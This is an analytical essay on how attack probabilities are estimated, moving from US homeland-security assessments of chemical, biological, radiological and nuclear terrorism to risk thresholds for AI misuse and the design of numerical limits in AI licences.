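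Many respondents also seem to have answered 50%. About 12% of answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring range. Some may have believed the odds were even, while others probably meant that they had no idea. Both answers count the same in the average.

The ranking of the four attacks was weak too. In the reconstructed answers, radiological attack came out significantly more likely than nuclear attack. But when Booker and colleagues compared only the published averages, they found no significant differences among the four five-year risks. That test is too strict, because it treats the answers to each question as if they came from different people. A fairer test would compare each expert's own answers, which requires the unpublished data.

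Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but of the 119 documents Booker and colleagues found citing it, they classed 105 as uncritical, including 15 that raised doubts and used the figures anyway. Of the 94 documents that quoted numbers, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Their online appendix, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), quotes an argument that the top of the experts' range for a nuclear attack, 50%, would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom, 10%. The same passage describes the 29.2% as the risk of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world.

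### Biases in both directions

One argument that experts overestimate these risks is that people who worry about unconventional weapons are more likely to make a career of studying them, and their work seems more important if the danger is great. Lugar's respondents fit this description. Of the 84 who answered a question about their own country's spending on non-proliferation, 79% thought it too low and none thought it too high. Detlof von Winterfeldt, who defended the use of attack probabilities for DHS, used the survey in a paper on nuclear detection but judged its figures "probably too high due to common biases in probability estimation".

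The history of attacks supports the same conclusion. *CBRN Terrorism*, from the terrorism research consortium START, counts at least 558 recorded incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, most of which did not involve a genuine weapon of mass destruction. A 2018 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, argued that such weapons were out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios. The University of Maryland's *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) calls several official and semi-official bioterrorism scenarios of the early 2000s greatly exaggerated, and denies that the BTRA was a threat assessment.

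A group may also have an opportunity and not use it. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* recounts that when Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, Western intelligence agencies feared it would use radioactive sources held there. After the city's liberation, it emerged that the group had never touched them. An analyst who had inferred the threat from the group's hostility and its access to the material would have overestimated it. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the group may have lacked the skill to use the sources or not known what it had.

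Experts can also underestimate risk, mostly by leaving things out. They will not put a probability on a scenario that is missing from the list they are given. The National Research Council committee that reviewed DHS's risk analysis in 2010 thought that asking experts to judge attacks they had never imagined would only add more guesswork. Definitions can also exclude threats. In calculating homeland security grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had counted only foreign terrorist groups and people they inspired, so domestic terrorism added nothing to the threat score.

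Past failures are also a poor guide if attackers become more capable. According to the NDU Press article, changes in technology could dramatically alter the situation.

The evidence of overestimation is stronger, but it comes from surveys and public scenarios, so it does not show that the BTRA's experts made the same error.

### Official assessments after 2008

DHS kept producing the BTRA every two years, and a January 2007 presidential directive required it to add an assessment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together. In 2010, a National Research Council committee examined the results as part of a review of six DHS methods. Apart from the natural hazard models, it found none of the methods yet adequate to support the department's decisions, "because their validity and reliability are untested".

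This finding concerns missing checks and does not show that the numbers were wrong. When committee members asked whether anyone had validated TRAM, a tool used to rank the risks to transport facilities, the contractors said it had passed "face validation". This meant that experts had seen no results that surprised them, or that the developers had adjusted the model when they did. Because the model was adjusted to agree with the experts, its results cannot show whether they are right.

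DHS did not always check its estimates, even when it could. Its modellers projected the economic damage from Hurricane Ike but never compared the projection with the actual damage. They said the storm had taken a different path from the one they had assumed, but the committee pointed out that they could have rerun the model with the real path.

The committee had "serious doubts" about the BTRA's usefulness and reliability. DHS said it was acting on most of the 2008 criticisms, but the committee thought the changes were incremental. The model was still so complex that only Battelle could run it, and still needed more judgments than the small pool of experts could support.

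The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and medicines against such attacks, had declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 BTRAs, a parallel chemical assessment, or the combined assessment of 2008. Its staff complained mainly that they received a finished document without the software or data. For example, they wanted to group all the attacks whose victims would need help breathing, because one purchase might serve them all. A DHS official replied that the Food and Drug Administration, the Defense Department and the White House were satisfied with the assessments. The health department's complaint would apply even if the probabilities were accurate, so it is not evidence that they were wrong.

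When FEMA divided grant money, threat counted for 20% of the risk score in most programmes and consequences for 80%. In some programmes, FEMA cut the weight of threat to 10%, partly to make the results less dependent on assumptions about it. Since the consequence score was based mostly on population, the National Research Council advised FEMA to say openly that it was distributing the money largely by population.

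The committee also advised against combining the risks of terrorism and natural disasters into one measure, which it thought was likely to be inaccurate or misleading. It preferred to present them side by side, each with its own units and uncertainties.

A year later another committee considered a question from Congress about whether PRA could help guard US nuclear weapons and materials. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using PRA to design security "at this time", because there was no comprehensive analytical basis for listing an adversary's strategies or estimating their chances of success. Unlike the usual objection, this one covers vulnerability as well as threat, so it also applies to estimates of risk conditional on an attack. The committee did recommend some of PRA's tools for understanding how a security system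 might fail, along with creative exercises for inventing attack scenarios. The 2016 committee on spent fuel was more willing to have experts estimate likelihoods.

Whether anybody used the assessments is a separate question, which Congress's auditors examined in GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004. GAO checked 12 plans for responding to attacks:

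- Two drew directly on the assessments, because the planners thought them more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions.
- For seven, officials said the assessments had provided background, but could not document how.
- Three did not use them, and for two of these the officials had not known that the assessments existed.

GAO asked DHS to write down when its staff should consult the assessments. DHS agreed, then put the work on hold indefinitely, and GAO closed the recommendation in 2016 as not implemented. By then DHS was trying to estimate how much risk each of 102 programmes could remove. This work was at an early stage, but it was closer to what the Academies committee had wanted in 2008 because it linked risk to a choice between defences.

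According to GAO, DHS chose the laboratory work that updated the BTRA's data on agents by looking for facts that were very uncertain and had a large effect on the estimated consequences. Laboratory work can narrow that uncertainty, but it can do little about the uncertainty over who will attack.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is more accepting of expert judgment than the 2011 report. It concludes that analysts can use good elicitation practices from other fields, although some features of nuclear war and terrorism may make this difficult. It says they should state their assumptions about adversaries' capabilities, intentions and possible actions, and show how these affect the result. That would make an estimate easier to challenge, but it would not test whether the estimate is accurate.

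More recent work has not tested how well attack estimates hold up in practice. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* finds that the methods are still fragmented in theory and in practice, and proposes a Bayesian procedure that starts from analysts' judgments and revises them as evidence arrives. Booker and colleagues recommend that future surveys ask experts for a range and for their reasoning, which would at least show whether an expert who answered "50%" meant even odds or didn't know.

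### Tests that would help

Scoring attack estimates requires many forecasts and some attacks. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who always says zero gets the best possible score until an attack happens. If there is no attack, a forecast of 27% scores 0.073 and a forecast of zero scores 0. If there is an attack, they score 0.53 and 1.

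A test of calibration, which compares forecasts of 10%, for example, with how often such events occur, has the same difficulty. To test whether a panel's estimates are double the true rate, an analyst needs enough independent forecasts that about 20 events would occur if the estimates were right. The chance of 12 or fewer events would then be only 4%, compared with 79% if the true rate were half the estimate.

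| Probability the panel gives each event | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 |

One forecast a year for each of roughly 195 countries would produce 2,000 forecasts in just over ten years, but 200,000 would take about a thousand years. Forecasts can therefore be scored directly for events that happen somewhere fairly often, such as attempts to acquire a dangerous material, arrests for plotting, or small failed attacks. DHS could ask its experts each year how many of these events to expect, of what kind and from which groups, and publish the scores even if the forecasts stay secret. The 2010 committee had already urged DHS to track the reliability of its experts' assumptions over time.

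These scores would be flawed. The police find more plots when they look harder, so a forecaster could judge attackers correctly and still be wrong about arrests. Good scores on common plots would also not prove that the same experts can judge a catastrophic attack. Poor scores would be more informative, because experts who cannot predict common attempts are unlikely to do better with rare ones.

Rankings need less data. DHS could give two separate panels the same intelligence and questions, then check whether they put the same agents in the top tier. If they did not, the ranking would depend on who sat on the panel. Lugar's office, or whoever now holds the files, could release the 85 sets of answers without names, and an analyst could split them at random many times to see how often the two halves rank the four attacks in the same order. Rankings that pass these tests would still need to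 be checked against events, because two panels can share a mistake, as Lugar's experts did about the spread of nuclear weapons.

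## How AI risk thresholds treat deliberate misuse

AI developers and governments now set limits meant to stop people from using AI models to cause a catastrophe, but hardly any include a probability. Some researchers do estimate the probability of an AI-enabled attack, which requires estimating how many people will attempt one.

### What each kind of limit measures

A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. For example, a regulator might say that a model may not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why, such as matching specialists on a test of laboratory knowledge. Developers can usually still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but they must first add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.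 Testers then try to get past the safeguards and report how often they succeed.

In a hypothetical example, an attempt at a catastrophic attack has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI and a one in 2,000 chance with a new model. A very good capability test would measure that difference, and a test of the safeguards might show that they stop 90% of the people who try to misuse the model. The added risk also depends on how many people attempt the attack, which neither test measures.

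| Attempts per year | Added annual risk without safeguards | Added annual risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 0.08 points |
| 60 | 2.4 points | 0.24 points |

Under a limit of 0.1 points, the same model with the same safeguards passes if there are 20 attempts a year and fails if there are 60. The table also assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts, but a model that makes an attack look feasible may attract people who would otherwise never have tried one.

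### The 2024 proposal

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked out how a risk threshold could guide a capability threshold. They preferred risk thresholds in principle because a model's capabilities are only a proxy for risk. The harm also depends on how many malicious people use the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society is prepared. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

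They therefore recommended that a company first choose a risk threshold, then model how an AI system could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that threshold. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would base its decisions mainly on it. The risk estimate should be only one consideration in setting the capability threshold, alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design.

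In the example above, with 20 attempts a year and safeguards that stop 90% of misusers, the limit of 0.1 points allows the model to raise the chance of success from one in 10,000 to six in 10,000. With 60 attempts, it allows a rise to only about 2.7 in 10,000. The number of attempts therefore still matters under this approach, but the company uses it only once, when it sets the capability threshold, and nobody who later checks a model against that threshold will see it.

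Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. They warned that this can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may improve its defences. It can also make them too lax, because a company that imagines one determined attacker will underestimate the risk if there are dozens.

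Misuse raises two further problems in their account. First, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Second, it is unclear what a model's added risk should be measured against. If every company counts its competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can argue that its own model adds little, and all of them may behave recklessly.

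Other industries do not offer an obvious number to copy either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

### What companies and legislators have adopted

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards, and the leading developers have mostly used capabilities.

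The European Union came closer to asking for a risk threshold. Developers can voluntarily follow its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, vice-chaired one of the working groups behind the code. Developers who sign must specify criteria for accepting a "systemic risk", use them to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use the model.

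According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to set measurable risk tiers in advance, based on model capabilities. The Code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with identical models and risk estimates could reach opposite decisions and both comply.

Setting the tiers in advance prevents a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the results, which was one of the main reasons Koessler and colleagues wanted thresholds. But a company with a fixed limit still has an incentive to produce a low estimate, a problem they also raised. It can easily do this by lowering its estimate of the number of attackers, which is hard for outsiders to prove wrong.

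OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains its two capability thresholds in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. The word "could" makes these judgments about what is possible, so a pathway that one person a decade might try and one that a hundred people a year might try can both count as High.

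OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with frontier safety laws in mind, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". "Foreseeable" and "material" refer to likelihood without giving a figure, much as "credible" does in the NRC's security rules.

State legislators use the same approach. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition gives numbers for the harm but not for how probable it must be. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act build on frameworks that companies had written for themselves, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

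Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first of these companies to publish such a policy, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports since April.

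A risk report is a natural place to estimate how many people will try to misuse a model, and outside reviewers could question the estimate. But reporting a risk does not limit it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have committed to a maximum probability of catastrophe. Nor is Google DeepMind, whose 2024 Frontier Safety Framework also paired capability thresholds with safety measures.

### The American arrangements of 2026

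Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. He also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

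This capability threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that greatly helped with biological attacks but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order does not specify a probability, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not define a covered frontier model either.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. Anthropic's April announcement that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities had prompted the order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had allowed a broad release.

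Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing regime. He accepted that no single step created one, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objected mainly that officials can approve or block a model in secret, without a published standard or authority from Congress.

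The description seems fair for the summer of 2026. The framework is voluntary on paper, but a developer that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's product has a strong reason to cooperate. It is less clear what a developer must show to get approval. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

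The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Nothing published suggests that the framework contains a probability, but without those documents outsiders cannot rule it out.

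Koessler and colleagues had complained that companies understand the models while governments understand the attackers. An intelligence agency that tests models has both kinds of knowledge, so the NSA is better placed than any company to estimate how many capable groups would use a model for an attack. The order asks it only to measure capabilities and choose a threshold. The NSA may consider attackers when it chooses, but if so, that judgment is classified too.

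### A survey on biological risk

Biological attacks are the misuse that AI developers worry about most, and there is no useful count of past attempts. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Respondents estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if large language models reached certain capabilities, and if governments or companies adopted various safeguards.

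The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models had several specified capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Leading models have since far outperformed individual expert virologists on a test of this kind, so the higher figure is no longer purely hypothetical.

The survey provides the kind of conditional estimates that Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended to DHS. It also connects a capability threshold to a risk threshold, as Koessler and colleagues wanted. A regulator who accepted the median figures could say that a model with the listed capabilities adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual probability of a large epidemic, or about one extra large epidemic every 83 years.

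Each answer depends on an unstated number of attackers, though. A fivefold rise in risk could mean that five times as many people make a serious attempt, that each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, or some mixture. An expert can give 1.5% without deciding which. The difference matters for policy because better safeguards on a model reduce the help each attacker gets, whereas police and intelligence work reduces the number of attackers. The plain meaning of "human-caused" could also cover an accidental release from a laboratory, as well as deliberate misuse.

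Experience will not show whether an annual risk of 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely either way (97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one).

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. Before the trial, Active Site asked the institute to collect forecasts of the result and to record how the forecasters' views on biological risk would change depending on what the trial found. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute reports that the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

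The trial is an advance because it measures uplift in people, not just a model's score on a test. It provides evidence about whether an attempt would succeed, but none about how many people would want to make one. The respondents' agreement is also hard to interpret, since they received two kinds of information and people often move towards a group's average simply because they have seen it.

### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

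Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts have at least some data on how many people carry them out. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used such data to build the most explicit estimates of misuse so far. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, described nine kinds of attack, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they calculated

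expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attacker must complete every step of an attack, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step. An event tree uses the same arithmetic, but starts with a pipe-break frequency instead of the first two terms.

They first estimated baselines without useful AI from threat intelligence, reports by police and security companies, and case studies, and an expert reviewed each one. To estimate the effect of AI, they linked each term to one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models. One has 40 hacking puzzles and the other has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts estimated how many groups would attempt an attack, and how often each step would succeed, if AI could solve a given task.

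The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence, then revised these after discussion with the others. With ten terms and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make about 50 such estimates. Repeating this for all nine scenarios was too much work, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

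The estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI available in October 2025, and significantly higher for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. This is partly because the team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The ranking of the four terms is more informative. No single term was the main cause of the increase in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause in any of them. The simulated experts reasoned that attacking more often raises criminals' risk of arrest, and that criminals lack the infrastructure for many more attacks.

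The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about chances of success. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed one, which limits how far apart two estimates of it can be. If an attack already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make success at most two and a half times as likely, but one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another twenty times as many.

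That explanation is probably right, but it does not help a regulator, who needs the product of all four terms and so still faces the full disagreement. The benchmark also provides better evidence for some terms than for others. Solving a hacking puzzle is some evidence that a step in an attack would work, but much weaker evidence of how many people will attempt an attack.

Comparing the human experts with the language model shows how much the quantities matter. The model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about eleven times smaller, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the eight scenarios based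 only on the language model may therefore be underestimates. The humans' estimates may also have been too high, since nobody knows the right answer.

A few high estimates pulled the human experts' average above the range that contained the middle half of the estimated distribution. A regulator who compared the average with a limit could therefore reach a different decision from one who used the median, even with the same answers from the same nine experts. Some experts also seem to have been careless or confused. One estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard.

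In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used current AI. One explanation was that the tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. The other was a flaw in the method. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the very high values and lowered the average. The two exceptions are therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless when experts use it.

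The team also examined whether AI would lead attackers to choose different targets, the problem Brown and Cox raised about terrorists. For ransomware, the models predicted more attackers against small companies but little change against large ones. For infrastructure sabotage, the predicted number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones. But each scenario has its own estimate of the number of attackers, so the method does not track a criminal group that switches from one kind of attack to another. It also holds defences constant, although defenders can use AI too.

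The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because the developer has published the model's parameters. They therefore describe the risk without safeguards, and a company comparing its own model with a limit would have to account for the results of its safeguard tests. The estimates are also becoming outdated. The best AI of October 2025 solved 55% of the hacking puzzles and 12.5% of the vulnerability tasks, and Anthropic announced Mythos six months later. The figures for an AI that solves every task are probably the better guide now.

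Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see which term they disagree about, which a rating of "high" or "medium" would not show. They explain that the baseline data are poor because criminals do not report failed attempts and companies often hide successful attacks. Criminals also change their methods from year to year. But ransomware attacks are frequent enough that someone could compare the predicted number of attackers with police and insurance records within a year or two, which is impossible for the epidemic forecasts.

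## What the objections imply for a numerical limit in an AI licence

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI companies' policies and found none that stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Some people outside the companies want such a limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, it should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of human extinction. He said present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 guideline for core melts was one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than the meltdown figure Russell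 used.

Russell's limit covers extinction by any route. A limit on misuse alone would have to account for attackers, so it raises the question that divided DHS, the Academies committee and the NRC. Could a regulator refuse a licence because the annual probability of a catastrophe caused by misuse exceeds a stated number?

### One model and three attempt rates

Suppose a licence limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in 10,000 a year. Everyone agrees that an attempt made with the model's help has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and they disagree only about how many people will try.

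| Attempts per year | Annual probability of catastrophe | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Ten times under |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Ten times over |

If the regulator thinks the three rates equally likely, the median risk is at the limit. The mean rate is (0.1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 3.7 attempts a year, so the mean risk is 3.7 times the limit. Whether the risk meets the limit therefore depends on the attempt rate, which is the input with the least evidence, and on how the regulator summarises the disagreement about it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same choice under European law, where a cautious assessor can use an upper quantile of a harm's probability and one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use a lower quantile.

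If probability means a degree of belief, the mean is the right summary. A regulator who gives each of the three rates a one-third chance must, to be consistent, put the annual risk at about 3.7 in 10,000, and should refuse the licence. The highest rate, ten attempts a year, accounts for 90% of that mean. If the regulator gave it less than about a 5% chance, and split the rest evenly between the other two rates, the model would pass. The decision could therefore depend on whether experts put that chance at 4% or 6%, a difference few panels could defend.

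### How each view would decide

Ezell and von Winterfeldt would have the regulator ask experts to estimate the attempt rate, assuming the model is licensed. They could support refusing the licence on the basis of that estimate. Their advice to prefer relative judgments helps little here, because the limit needs an absolute figure.

The Academies committee would derive the attackers' choices from their goals. Its decision tree started once someone had decided to attack, so it gives no annual rate of attempts, but adversarial risk analysis can supply one by letting simulated attackers choose not to attack. This would capture how an AI model that improves the odds of success can also attract more attempts, which a fixed rate misses. Suppose that without the model there is one attempt a year, with a one in 100,000 chance of success. If the model raises that chance tenfold and attracts ten times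 as many attempts, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 1,000 a year. An analyst who assumed that attempts stayed at one a year would calculate a risk of one in 10,000, exactly at the limit.

SaferAI faced this objection when it published *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an essay on its cybercrime models. A commenter suggested that the number of attacks would skyrocket once an attack became very profitable. SaferAI's researchers agreed and said that the biggest drawback of their models for now was probably that they were static. They had treated the terms as independent because linking them would require experts to estimate even more numbers.

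*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) comes closer to the committee's approach. It models a game in which the defender commits to a design and the attacker reads it before choosing how much effort to spend. The attacker's goals and costs, and the offensive capability that AI provides, are unknown, so the analysis uses a range of attacker types as a stress test without estimating which exist. This can help a regulator choose safeguards that hold up against many attackers, but it cannot show that a risk is below one in 10,000.

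The NRC would not accept the number. If an AI regulator copied the NRC's reactor safety goals, the limit would apply only to accidents, and separate security rules would deal with misuse. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives a more general argument for this reluctance. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With frontier AI, some of the relevant events may not be on anyone's list. Regulators of medicines or workplaces, by contrast, generally know which harms to look for and have established models of how often they occur. The uncertainty about AI is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it does not settle whether the regulator should grant the licence.

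An analyst who, like the RAND team, wants to avoid relying on a single attack probability would check whether the verdict holds across the whole range of attempt rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | Risk at 0.1 attempts a year | Risk at 10 attempts a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | Passes throughout |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Depends on the rate |
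| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Fails throughout |

With this range, the attempt rate affects the decision only when the chance of success lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Outside that band, a regulator could use the limit to grant or refuse the licence without settling the attempt rate. Within it, the regulator could ask the developer for better safeguards until the model passes even at ten attempts a year. The range is still a judgment, and someone who thinks 100 attempts a year plausible would want a lower chance of success. Using a numerical limit this way seems the most defensible option, but it is an inference from the nuclear and bioterrorism disputes, and none of the works on AI discussed here proposes it.

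### Four ways to write the limit

A licence need not limit the annual probability directly. The table compares that design with three others.

| What the licence limits | Does it need an attempt rate? | What it leaves out | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of catastrophe | Yes | Attackers who would use another model anyway | Assume few attempts |
| Success per attempt by a specified attacker | No | The number of attackers, and attackers of other kinds | Argue for a weak attacker |
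| Uplift over a baseline | Yes, if stated per year | Risk already present in the baseline | Argue for a dangerous baseline |
| Capability, with tested safeguards | Only when someone sets the threshold | The likelihood of harm | Test the model with too little effort |

An absolute limit on each model's risk does not cap the combined risk from all models. Suppose ten attackers a year are spread evenly across ten similar models. Each model faces one attempt a year and is exactly at the limit of one in 10,000, but the combined risk is one in 1,000. If the number of attackers stays the same, each model looks safer as the regulator licenses more of them. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but the regulator would then have to divide the permitted risk among competitors.

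The number of people a single event could kill matters as well. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, suggested a design target of one death a year per 100 million people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites his work as an example of the kind of publicly accepted limit that AI lacks. If a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 Americans had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the average American's annual risk of dying from it would be about one in 340 million, well within Starr's target. A limit on individual risk alone would therefore allow a chance of a disaster that most people would regard as much worse than 10,000 deaths in separate accidents.

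**A limit on success by a specified attacker** works like the design basis threat. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix the description before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Zhang argues that developers now often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. Two companies that assume different attackers can get different results from equally dangerous models.

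Because this design leaves out the attempt rate, it also does not count the combined risk from many unskilled attackers. Suppose the specified attacker is an expert team with a one in 20,000 chance of success, and one such team tries each year. The model passes a limit of one in 10,000 per attempt. If 500 novices also try each year, each with a one in a million chance of success, together they add ten times as much risk as the team does.

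An attacker's chance of success can be guesswork too. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn companies' thresholds into common minimum ones. For cyberattacks they could draw on crime data and realistic simulations. For biological attacks they concluded that nobody could yet set a defensible minimum, because there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attempts, nobody has observed a complete success, and the harm is hypothetical. Multiplying the chances of each step can also understate an attacker's chance of success when there are several ways to complete a step. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, an attacker who can try them all succeeds about 27% of the time.

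**A limit on uplift** covers only the risk the model adds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to calculate it. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year, how long attackers spend on them, and how likely they are to succeed with and without the AI assistant. The uplift is the difference in risk between the two cases. The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it leaves out any new attackers the assistant might attract.

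A regulator could avoid having to estimate the attempt rate by limiting the ratio of an attack's chance of success with the model to its chance without it, but doubling a one in a billion chance is much less serious than doubling a one in 1,000 chance. The ratio is also meaningless when AI makes an entirely new attack possible. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that the baseline number of attackers and attempts can then be zero.

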